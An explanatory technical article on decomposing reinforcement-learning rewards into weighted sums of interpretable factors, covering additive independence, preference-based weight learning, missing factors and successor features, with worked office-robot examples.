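# Decomposing a scalar reward into a weighted sum of interpretable factors

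## What it means to write a reward as a weighted sum

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns one number to each step the agent takes or, if the agent is a language model, to each answer. Designers often calculate this number from several measured quantities, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. These quantities are the factors of the reward, which papers often call features, and a factor's weight determines how much it counts.

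At each step the agent is in a state, which describes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, usually partly by chance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

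### The office robot

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) illustrates these ideas with a robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. The reward of any state is the sum of three penalties: −3 for an unfilled coffee request, −2 for undelivered mail, and as low as −4 for an untidy lab.

A simpler relative of that robot has three factors, each equal to 1 on a step when the event happens and 0 otherwise: "coffee delivered", with weight 1; "mail delivered", with weight 0.5; and "ornament broken", with weight −2. Its reward is

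r = 1 × coffee delivered + 0.5 × mail delivered − 2 × ornament broken,

which is a case of the general form

r = w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + ... + w_dφ_d,

where φ_i is the value of factor i, w_i is its weight and d is the number of factors. A step on which the robot delivers coffee and knocks over the ornament earns 1 − 2 = −1.

Because the weights stay the same from step to step, the return is also a weighted sum, with each factor's value replaced by its discounted total. Suppose the robot delivers coffee on its second step, breaks the ornament on its third and delivers the mail on its fourth. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 0.9 for coffee, 0.81 for the ornament and 0.729 for mail, so the return is 0.9 − 2 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729, or about −0.36. Computing the weighted reward at each step and then adding up the discounted rewards gives the same result.

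Adding rewards over time is a separate assumption from adding over factors. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving mail in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express this rule unless the designer includes the waiting time in the state, which adds many states.

### When the form has content

Any reward function can be written as a weighted sum, because the reward itself can be the only factor, with weight 1. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the form "not restrictive". They also describe the opposite extreme, with one factor for every possible combination of state, action and next state, so that the weights are just a list of all the rewards. A world with 20 states and 4 actions would need 1,600 such factors,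 and they would not make the reward any easier to understand.

So a weighted sum constrains the reward only if something restricts the factors. For example, suppose a user cares about coffee and mail only if they arrive together, so the reward should be 1 when both come on the same step and 0 otherwise. No weighting of the robot's three factors can express this. Coffee alone earns 0, so its weight must be 0, and the same goes for mail, but then both together also earn 0 instead of 1. Adding a fourth factor, "coffee and mail delivered together", fixes this.

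Shi and Knox (2026) rely on this flexibility in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They defend linear rewards partly with an older argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, that a designer can keep the sum linear and move any nonlinearity into the factors. That is true, but it means that whether a reward is linear always depends on the particular list of factors. One useful restriction is to require a short list that a person can measure and understand. Barreto and colleagues use another, holding the factors fixed across a family of tasks and defining each task by its weights. The claim that a new task belongs to the family is then substantive, because it can be false.

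### Additive independence

The robot's user who wants coffee and mail only together violates an assumption called additive independence, which informally means that each factor contributes the same amount whatever values the others take. Decision theorists define it more precisely using gambles. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) call factors additively independent for a person if that person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each value of each factor the same probability, regardless of which values occur together.

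Either of two coin flips could decide what the robot delivers. In the first, heads brings both coffee and mail, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only coffee, and tails brings only mail. Coffee and mail each have a one-half chance in both gambles, so any weighted sum of the two factors gives the gambles the same expected reward, which is 0.75 with the weights 1 and 0.5. If a user prefers the second gamble, perhaps because it guarantees a delivery, no weighted sum of these factors can represent that preference.

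Bacchus and Grove state the general result that additive independence holds exactly when the person's utility (the decision theorist's counterpart of reward) is a sum of functions that each depend on one factor. For a yes-or-no factor such as "coffee delivered", any such function is a weight times the factor, plus a constant, so the weighted sum follows. For a graded factor such as tidiness, additive independence still allows the function to be any curve. A single weight is enough only if each extra degree of tidiness is worth the same, or if the designer builds the curve into the factor.

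Preferring more of every factor, whatever the levels of the others, is not enough to justify a weighted sum. Bacchus and Grove describe an agent whose utility is 5 if it is healthy and wealthy, 2 if only healthy, 1 if only wealthy and 0 if neither. This agent prefers health at either level of wealth, and wealth at either level of health. If all four outcomes are equally likely, its expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. If it instead has a one-half chance of being both healthy and wealthy, and is otherwise neither, its expected utility is 2.5. Health has probability one half in both gambles, and so does wealth, so a weighted sum would give both gambles the same expected utility, but this agent prefers the second.

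*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls the independence condition behind additive utilities quite strong and notes that it does not always hold in practice. Additive utilities are attractive because they are convenient. As *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains, they let an interviewer ask about each attribute without mentioning the rest, then bring the answers onto a common scale. Partial independence also helps. If coffee and mail interact but the ornament is independent of both, the reward is a joint function of coffee and mail plus a separate term for the ornament, so the designer has only one interaction to account for.

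### Who supplies the factors and the weights

Projects that use weighted sums differ in which parts of the reward are assumed to be known. Sometimes the designer supplies both the factors and the weights, as Boutilier and colleagues did with their robot's penalties. The reward is then fully specified, and the remaining problem is to find a good policy.

More often a project fixes the factors and learns the weights. Shi and Knox start with a plain-language description of the task, derive measurable outcomes from it (for a car journey, the duration in seconds or the cost in dollars), and fit the weights by asking a person to compare outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have two language models choose the factors in a conversation, with one playing the stakeholder, and then learn the weights from comparisons.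 Whoever chooses the factors, the weights can only express preferences about what is on the list. If "ornament broken" is missing, more data about the other factors can't add a penalty for breaking it, unless one of them happens to correlate with breakages. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people, allows factors that are hand-crafted, learned or extracted from a language model, but it also assumes that a set of candidate factors is available before the weights are learned.

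The remaining possibility is to learn factors and weights together. Barreto and colleagues tried this in a simulated building of four rooms, where an agent picked up objects whose values changed from task to task. One version of the agent received factors that predicted the reward perfectly. Another learned its own from the first 20 tasks, and it seemed to reach good performance sooner. The researchers suggest this may be because the learned factors were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent a denser signal. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to assume that factors useful for learning are the ones the designer used to build the task.

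Learned factors also come without names. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model (a learned model that scores a language model's answers) whose factors come from the model's internal activity. The researchers collected the texts that activated each factor and had the language model GPT-4o describe what they had in common. Such a description is a hypothesis about the factor, unlike "coffee delivered", which defines the factor it names.

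### Learning the weights from numbers or from comparisons

If the rewards themselves are observable, the weights can be estimated by regression. Suppose a log records a reward of 1 on a step with coffee alone, 0.5 on a step with mail alone, and −1 on a step where the robot delivered coffee and broke the ornament. Solving the three equations gives weights of 1 for coffee, 0.5 for mail and −2 for breaking the ornament. With noisy data, one gathers many more steps and chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between observed and predicted rewards. This works only if the factors vary separately. If coffee and mail had always arrived together, one could recover the sum of their weights, 1.5, but not the individual weights.

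People rarely hand out calibrated numbers, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each option i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a reward, p_i = e^(r_i), and the formula becomes

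P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

the logistic function of the difference in reward. Leaving discounting aside, a run in which the robot delivers only coffee (total reward 1) should beat a run in which it delivers only mail (0.5) about 62% of the time. A run with coffee and a broken ornament (−1) should beat a run in which nothing happens (0) about 27% of the time.

Learning then means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum, the difference in reward between two runs is the weighted sum of the differences in their factor totals, so fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with those factor differences as inputs.

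Comparisons provide less information about rewards than direct observation would. Adding 100 to the reward of both runs leaves every predicted choice the same, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of a reward model arbitrary for each prompt. Multiplying the robot's weights by ten does not change the ranking of runs, but it raises the predicted preference for coffee over mail from 62% to over 99%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model therefore estimates the size of the weights from how consistently people choose. If judges never waver, their choices cannot determine that size, and Shi and Knox, who make no allowance for noise, treat only the direction of the weight vector as meaningful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model for some of their experiments and a noiseless rule for others, and they warn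 that the Bradley-Terry assumption can be limiting.

A single choice also reveals little about individual factors. If a rater prefers the more cautious and more concise of two answers to a medical question, the choice does not show how much either quality counted. Separating their effects requires other pairs, in which the more cautious answer is not also the more concise one.

Ratings and comparisons performed similarly in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which collected both for the same prompts and language-model answers. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, regression on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, a standard Bradley-Terry model 91.5%, and a variant that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7%. The two kinds of data also seem to complement each other. Starting the Bradley-Terry variant from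 the regression model raised its score to 93.7%, and annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had received the same helpfulness rating. However, RewardBench measures only ranking, and a model can rank answers well with weights that misdescribe why people preferred them.

### Why anyone wants the decomposition

One reason to write a reward as a weighted sum is legibility. A person who reads the robot's three weights can see that the penalty for one broken ornament cancels the reward for two coffees, and can object. A neural network that returned the same rewards as single numbers would not show that trade-off.

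A weighted sum also lets the designer edit one factor at a time. If ornament turns out to be worthless, the designer can set its weight to 0 and leave the other weights alone. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* makes the same claim for learned factors. Changing a factor's weight doesn't affect the scores of answers in which the factor is inactive, because an inactive factor adds 0 to the sum. But the edit can have unintended effects if the factor doesn't measure what its label suggests.

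The decomposition also lets an agent reuse what it has learned. Barreto and colleagues mention a producer whose production line stays stable while the prices of its goods change. Changing the prices changes the weights but not the factors. If an agent has stored how much of each factor its policies produce, in the form of successor features, it can evaluate those policies under new weights without learning everything again.

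All of these uses depend more on the factors than on the sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concedes that, in practice, it is generally unknown whether a reward is linear in the chosen factors. Even a perfect fit would not show whether the factors belong to the task or only to one convenient way of writing the reward, which is the question to ask of any such decomposition. For example, 0.75 × (coffee + mail) + 0.25 × (coffee − mail) gives the robot exactly the same reward for its deliveries as the original weights do, but nobody would describe the robot's job in those terms.

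## Learning weights for factors that a designer has chosen

Once a designer has chosen the factors, only the weights are unknown, and each comparison a person makes rules out some possible weights. The design framework that Shi and Knox proposed in August 2026 uses this idea to output the region of weights consistent with all of the person's comparisons.

### From objectives to a list of factors

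The designer begins by listing what the task should achieve and asking why each item matters, until the answers reach more fundamental goals. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time, so the designer replaces them with that one goal. The designer then chooses a measurement to represent each goal, such as peak acceleration for collisions. An agent may score well on a measurement without achieving the goal. Shi and Knox address this by using several measurements per goal, chosen so that an agent can't easily game all of them at once.

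This tends to produce too many candidates, some of them redundant. Shi and Knox prune them using a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it affects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the least burdensome selection that covers everything the designer cares about.

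Suppose that route length and waits at doors determine the office robot's delivery time, and that delivery time determines the temperature of the coffee. The designer cares about delivery time and temperature. Measuring route length costs 1, waits 4, delivery time 2 and temperature 5. Selecting delivery time covers both factors the designer cares about at a cost of 2, while covering them with route length and waits would cost 5. The reward therefore has a term for delivery time but none for temperature.

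This works only if the graph is complete. If loose lids also cool the coffee and nobody drew that arrow, the reward won't penalise loose lids. Even with a correct graph, a weighted cause may be a poor substitute for its effect. If someone minds the coffee's temperature only when it drops below 50 degrees, a single weight on delivery time can't express that threshold.

### Why the reward is linear

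The linear form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Shi and Knox take their defence of it from Ng and Russell's 2000 work on that problem. Ng and Russell also argued that linear rewards keep the computation feasible.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version of the method, which assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate runs with higher rewards. When the reward is linear, the learner compares the average factor totals in the demonstrations with the averages in runs that are likely under the current weights. If people demonstrate two coffees and one mail, but the current weights lead to one coffee and two mails, the learner raises the weight on coffee and lowers the weight on mail. It repeats this until the averages match. Two demonstrations with the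 same factor totals therefore have the same effect on the weights, even if they differ in other ways.

Shi and Knox have a further reason for assuming linearity, which is that their method of choosing questions depends on it.

### How an answer cuts the space of weights

The robot's three weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. When a person prefers run A to run B, the weighted sum of A's factor totals minus B's must be positive (or zero, if the person is indifferent). The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. Each new answer adds a half-space, and the weights that remain possible are those inside all of them.

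Suppose the user prefers one coffee to one mail, and three mails to one coffee. Without discounting, this means that 3w_mail > w_coffee > w_mail, so both weights must be positive. Dividing by w_coffee shows that the ratio w_mail/w_coffee lies between 1/3 and 1. The robot's original weights, 1 for coffee and 0.5 for mail, give a ratio of 0.5, which is within this range.

A good next question splits the remaining range in half, whatever the answer. The midpoint here is 2/3, so the question is whether the user prefers two coffees or three mails. A user whose true ratio is 0.5 values the coffees at 2 and the mails at 1.5 and chooses the coffees, which narrows the range to between 1/3 and 2/3. Seven such questions, including this one, would narrow the original range to a width of less than 0.01.

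With more factors, the remaining region has no single midpoint. One of Shi and Knox's options is to cut through its analytic centre, the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of factors, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. The default starting region contains only positive weights, so the designer must either replace "ornament broken" with "ornament intact" or widen the region to include negative weights.

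The algorithm constructs a pair of outcomes instead of searching through recorded runs, so that it gets exactly the right cut. But the most informative pair may be hard for a person to judge. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had this problem with a different selection rule in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. In their driving simulator, one question asked people to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and drove backwards. They switched to showing runs that were each optimal for some plausible set of weights. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers or moving the outcomes closer to familiar ones, although this moves the cut away from the centre.

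Shi and Knox report no experiment or user study. They base their case for efficiency on mathematical results about cutting methods, which assume that every answer is correct. They also guarantee that the answers will never conflict, because each cut passes through the remaining region and either answer leaves some weights possible. But this also means that a mistake never shows up as a contradiction.

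For example, suppose the user whose true ratio is 0.5 mistakenly chooses three mails over two coffees. The range becomes 2/3 to 1, which excludes the true ratio. Even if the user answers every later question correctly, the estimate settles near 2/3 with no sign of a problem. A Bradley-Terry model would keep 0.5 possible, because it allows for occasional errors.

### Weights that the data leave undetermined

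No route in these comparisons breaks the ornament, so the difference in that factor is always 0 and its weight drops out of every inequality. Weights of −2, 0 and 2 all fit the answers equally well, but they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a shortcut breaks the ornament but lets the robot deliver one more piece of mail. The robot avoids the shortcut if the weight is −2 but takes it if the weight is 0.

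An algorithm that generates its own comparisons should eventually include a breakage in one, because the region stays wide in that direction, but a robot that learns from demonstrations has only what people showed it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu, proposes a way to find the gaps in those demonstrations. If people attend to a factor, its value should vary little across their demonstrations, so wide variation suggests that they neglected it. The robot then names the neglected factors and asks for new demonstrations. On its own, this signal would miss the ornament, since a factor that equals 0 in every demonstration doesn't vary. A detector must also account for how much the factor could have varied.

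In October 2026 the same researchers had the robot ask people to compare two options instead of asking for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sorts its factors into those that people taught well, those they neglected and those that a language model identifies as irrelevant to the task. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught factors, discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then picks the comparison expected to be most informative. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected factors, so the two options tend to differ in those factors.

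The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm that carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant factors and four distractors. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant factors. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected factors, the new method outperformed standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the stove configurations. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught factor as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

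Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene, with and without the corrected starting estimates, and with and without a sentence telling them which factor to focus on. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. But every condition used the correct list of neglected factors, and the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The study therefore supports the robot's method of asking questions once the neglected factors are known, but it did not test with people how well the robot detects those factors.

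Telling people to focus on one factor also has a drawback. If the robot's user attends only to the ornament, the answers can show that w_ornament is negative but not how large the penalty should be. To show its size, the user has to weigh a broken ornament against something else. Preferring no delivery to a coffee with a broken ornament gives the half-space w_coffee + w_ornament < 0. Preferring three coffees with one breakage to no delivery gives 3w_coffee + w_ornament > 0. The penalty is then between one and three times the weight on coffee. In the simulations with one neglected factor, focused questions helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about such trade-offs.

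### Factors missing from the list

Bobu and colleagues use a person's corrective pushes on a robot arm to detect factors missing from the designer's list. The robot calculates the most efficient push that would have changed its known factors in the same way. If the actual push took much more effort, the person was probably trying to change something else. For example, a robot that tracks only its height and the tilt of a cup can't explain why someone pushes it sideways, away from a laptop.

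The person then teaches the missing factor by moving the arm from a place where the factor's value is high to a place where it is low, such as from above the laptop to a safe distance. Every earlier position on this path should have a higher value than every later one, so a path with 31 recorded positions, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the factor from these pairs, and the robot then uses the original correction to estimate the factor's weight.

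In all three tasks, when an expert taught one missing factor, the resulting reward was closer to the true reward than one from a neural network trained on demonstrations. This was also true when 12 novices taught the factor in a simulator, but the advantage was no longer reliable when all the factors came from novices. The novices also knew which factor to teach, whereas someone correcting a robot at home would first have to work out what was bothering them.

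Katz and colleagues learn an extra factor from the same comparisons as the weights, so no one has to teach it separately. They started with four hand-written factors for driving (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth, computed by a neural network. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and model selection, and another 75 for testing. The added factor improved predictions of 14 drivers' choices, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four factors already predicted best.

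The learned factor improved predictions but made the weights harder to interpret. For one driver, it combined heading, collision avoidance and a preference for driving to the left of the other car. For some drivers, it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading factor was large enough to cancel this out. Anyone who read that weight alone would overestimate how much those drivers cared about heading.

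A designer can also do without a list of factors. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains neural networks to calculate the reward directly from the robot's state. In two simulated tasks, this method performed about as well as one that started with all the relevant factors. Mehta and Losey's networks learned from demonstrations, corrections and preferences, while the neural network in Bobu and colleagues' comparison learned only from demonstrations, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A designer may therefore not need a list of factors to get good behaviour, but without one, a person has no weights to inspect or edit.

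### Asking people about single factors

A person who compares two outcomes usually knows why they prefer one. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collect these reasons in two ways. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer overall and which has the better colour, size and so on. They also ask people to describe what mattered to their choice, and treat any factor a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. The algorithm can then swap the values of the omitted factors and keep the person's choice the same.

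Suppose the office robot's user prefers two coffees to one mail and mentions only the coffee. The preference implies 2w_coffee > w_mail, which limits how valuable mail can be. Moving the mail to the other run creates a second comparison, two coffees and one mail against nothing, which implies 2w_coffee + w_mail > 0 and so limits how harmful mail can be.

The danger is that people also leave out things they care about. For example, a user comparing two runs that both spare the ornament has no reason to mention it. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appear in the comparison, so nothing changes in this case. They also describe a version that would substitute any possible value, which would wrongly teach the robot that breaking the ornament doesn't matter.

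In simulations with six mushroom factors, the combined method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when only one factor mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, although the participants applied reward functions that the researchers gave them. Participants who answered questions about every factor took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only compared mushrooms. Participants who compared mushrooms and explained their choices showed no significant increase in time or difficulty, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

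Questions about single factors also work only if people have preferences about each factor separately. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people may not, and give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no general view about the colour or bounciness of balls. Similarly, the office worker who wants coffee and mail only if they arrive together has no separate preference about coffee, because whether coffee is better than no coffee depends on the mail.

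## Successor features: reusing behaviour when the weights change

Even when the robot knows the weights, it still has to find a good policy, usually by trial and error, and it may have to start again if the user's priorities change. Successor features, which record how much of each factor a policy produces on average, avoid much of this repetition.

### Separating the weights from the behaviour

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. If r(1), r(2) and so on are the rewards on successive steps, then

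Q(s, a) = E[r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + ...],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. Now let each reward be a weighted sum. Write φ(t) for the list of factor values on step t, w for the list of weights, and φ(t)·w for the sum of each factor times its weight. Substituting gives

Q(s, a) = E[φ(1)·w + γφ(2)·w + γ²φ(3)·w + ...].

The weights are the same on every step and don't depend on chance, so they can move outside both the sum and the average:

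Q(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γφ(2) + γ²φ(3) + ...]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The entries of ψ(s, a) are the successor features, one for each factor. They depend on the policy and on how the world responds to it, but not on the weights.

An agent can learn them from experience, because the total from now on equals this step's factors plus the discounted total from the next step:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γψ(s', a')],

where s' is the next state and a' is the action the policy takes there. This is the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning normally applies to rewards, with the factors in their place. Any method that learns values from rewards can therefore learn successor features. The office robot simply learns three predictions instead of one.

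Barreto and colleagues present successor features as a generalisation of the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Dayan's version describes a state by how often, with discounting, the agent can expect to visit each state later under a fixed policy. Multiplying each expected count by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the value. This needs one factor per state, which is impractical when there are very many states or the states are continuous. Successor features replace the states with any list of factors.

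### Two routes through the office

Suppose the robot has stored policies for two routes. On route A it delivers the coffee on its third step and the mail on its sixth. On route B it delivers the mail on its second step and the coffee on its seventh. Neither route damages the ornament. With γ = 0.9, the coffee entry for route A is 0.9² = 0.81 and the mail entry is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The table gives the successor features at the start of each route and the values calculated from them.

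| Route | ψ (coffee, mail, ornament) | Value with weights (1, 0.5, −2) | Value with weights (0.5, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.81, 0.59, 0) | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.53, 0.90, 0) | 0.98 | 1.17 |

The robot takes route A under the original weights. If the user changes the weights to 0.5 for coffee and 1 for mail, the robot switches to route B without any new learning. The two routes are equally good when the weight on mail is 0.9 times the weight on coffee.

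### Generalized policy improvement

At each step, the robot can calculate the value of every available action under every stored policy and take the action with the highest value, so it doesn't have to commit to one policy for the whole day. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement.

The result can be better than any of the stored policies. Suppose the robot has only two, one that delivers coffee and stops and one that delivers mail and stops. Under the original weights, the coffee policy looks better at first, so the robot delivers the coffee on its third step. The coffee policy would now earn no further reward, but the mail policy would, so the robot then delivers the mail. If that takes three more steps, the robot has followed route A, which neither stored policy follows on its own.

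The first theorem guarantees that this rule never does much worse than the best stored policy. If every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, then for every state and action

Q(s, a) ≥ max_i Q_i(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

where Q is the value of following the rule and Q_i is the value of following stored policy i.

To see why, suppose first that there are no errors. An agent that uses the rule for one step and then follows whichever stored policy is best from there does at least as well as any single stored policy, because it could have kept to that policy. Extending the rule to two steps, then three, and so on never lowers the value, because each extension replaces a stored policy's action with one that is at least as good. In the limit, the agent uses the rule throughout. With errors, each use of the rule can lose up to (1 + γ)ε, for a discounted total of up to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ).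 Adding one more ε for the gap between estimated and true values gives 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 the penalty is 20ε. An error of 0.01 in the robot's estimates therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, which is more than the difference between routes A and B under either set of weights.

A second theorem compares the rule with the best possible policy for the new weights. If the agent has stored an optimal policy for each of several earlier weight lists w_j, its loss on a new list w is at most

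(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

Here φ_max is the largest magnitude of the factor vector on any step, and ‖w − w_j‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two weight vectors. The rewards on the two tasks differ by at most φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖ on each step, so the discounted returns of any policy differ by at most φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖/(1 − γ). The 2 appears because the best achievable return may be that much higher on the new task, and the old policy's return may be that much lower.

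This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on tasks similar to ones it has solved, but the guarantee is loose. The robot's two weight lists are about 0.71 apart. If at most one event happens per step, φ_max is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of about 14, even though both routes are worth less than 1.2. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require a stored task within 0.005 of the new one. Experiments are needed to show how well the method works at ordinary distances.

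### The navigation and robot-arm experiments

Barreto and colleagues used a four-room building containing 12 objects in three classes. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up valuable objects and avoiding harmful ones on the way. Reaching the goal always earned 1, but the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps to a random number between −1 and 1. Each change began a new task, and there were 250 tasks in a row. The reward was an exact weighted sum of four factors, one for each class of object and one for the goal.

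The researchers compared successor features with Q-learning, which started from scratch on every task, and with an older method that sometimes follows policies from earlier tasks while learning a new one. Averaged over 30 runs, the older method earned roughly twice the return of Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice as much as the older method. The agents had some help, since they were told when the task changed and could store a new policy for every task.

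The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints, which had to move its tip to a target. There were 12 targets, but the agent trained on only four. As it practised one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. However, the factors were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had built the test tasks into the factors in advance. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can reuse behaviour when someone has anticipated what future tasks will be about.

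Both experiments also kept the environment's dynamics fixed. If someone locks a door on route A, the stored successor features become wrong even though the user's weights haven't changed. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second theorem to this case by adding penalties that grow with the difference between the old and new dynamics. It assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are also weighted sums of known factors. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, its method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, against 86.7% for a method that generalises only across rewards. A version of the method trained only on changes in dynamics reached 91.3%, so most of the gain in this test came from handling the dynamics.

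### Covering every possible set of weights

Neither theorem guarantees that the robot will find the best policy for new weights. Suppose the robot could take a route C, delivering the mail on its third step and the coffee on its fourth. This route's successor features are (0.73, 0.81, 0), so it is worth 1.13 under the original weights, slightly more than route A. But the robot judges each action by what would happen if it followed a stored policy afterwards. If both stored policies respond to a wrong turn by going back to the start, which delays the robot by two steps, the first step along route C looks worth at most 0.81 × 1.11, or about 0.90, so the robot chooses route A and never discovers C.

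Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, solve this problem by choosing carefully which policies to store. They borrow the convex coverage set from research on agents with several objectives. Such a set contains an optimal policy for every list of weights, with each policy represented by its successor features. Generalized policy improvement does at least as well as the best stored policy, so it is optimal for any weights once the set is complete and the values are exact.

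The algorithm that builds the set, optimistic linear support, starts with the cases in which only one factor counts. Ignoring the ornament, suppose it finds that route A is best when only coffee matters and route B when only mail matters. If the two weights add up to 1, each route's value changes linearly as weight shifts from one factor to the other. The two lines cross at about 0.53 for coffee and 0.47 for mail, where both routes are worth 0.71. Such a crossing is called a corner weight. An older theorem shows that the stored policies' largest possible shortfall always occurs at a corner weight, so the algorithm needs to check only the corner weights.

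The algorithm then calculates how much a new policy could improve on the current ones at the corner. No policy can have a coffee entry above 0.81 or a mail entry above 0.90, because routes A and B are the best for each factor alone. The best policy at the corner is therefore worth at most 0.85, an improvement of about 0.15. The algorithm trains a policy for those weights and finds route C, which is worth 0.77. Adding C creates two new corners, one where it ties with A and one where it ties with B. The algorithm next works on whichever corner has the most room for improvement, and it stops when no corner can be improved.

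Alegre and colleagues compared optimistic linear support with a method that always trains on the weights for which its current policies earn the least. In a version of the four-room task, that method did better over the first five policies but then stopped improving. A low return can mean that the task offers little reward under any policy, in which case more training is wasted. Optimistic linear support instead selects weights by the gap between the current return and what might be possible. On a robot arm with four targets, it solved the problem after five policies, while its competitors had only come close after fifteen.

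A complete set can be large, but the agent may not have to store all of it. In a game where a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time taken to reach it, the researchers stopped the algorithm after three policies, and generalized policy improvement over those three reproduced every policy in the complete set. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre (2025) also trains an additional policy that selects how to combine the stored ones. With a suitable choice of stored policies, the resulting behaviour is optimal for all linear rewards and some nonlinear ones.

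The 2022 algorithm assumes that weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Alegre and colleagues say that this loses no generality because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But rescaling cannot remove a minus sign, and the robot has a weight of −2 on breaking the ornament. Replacing that factor with "ornament intact" on each step, with weight 2, makes all the weights positive and adds 2 to every step's reward. If the robot's work goes on indefinitely, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. But if the task ends with the last delivery, the robot has a reason to delay it, since it earns 2 for every extra step.

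### Finding factors when nobody supplies them

An agent that isn't given a list of factors can learn one from the rewards of several related tasks. In the navigation experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained a single neural network to predict the rewards of the first 20 tasks. All the tasks shared the network's middle layer, and each had its own weights on that layer's outputs. Those outputs then served as the factors for later tasks.

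Zero-shot reinforcement learning is a harder problem, in which the agent first learns from records of what happened in an environment, without informative rewards. Given a reward function, it must then produce a good policy with no further training or planning. Many zero-shot methods use universal successor features, which replace the separate stored policies with one network. The network takes a list of weights as an additional input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), several methods share this framework and differ in their choice of factors.

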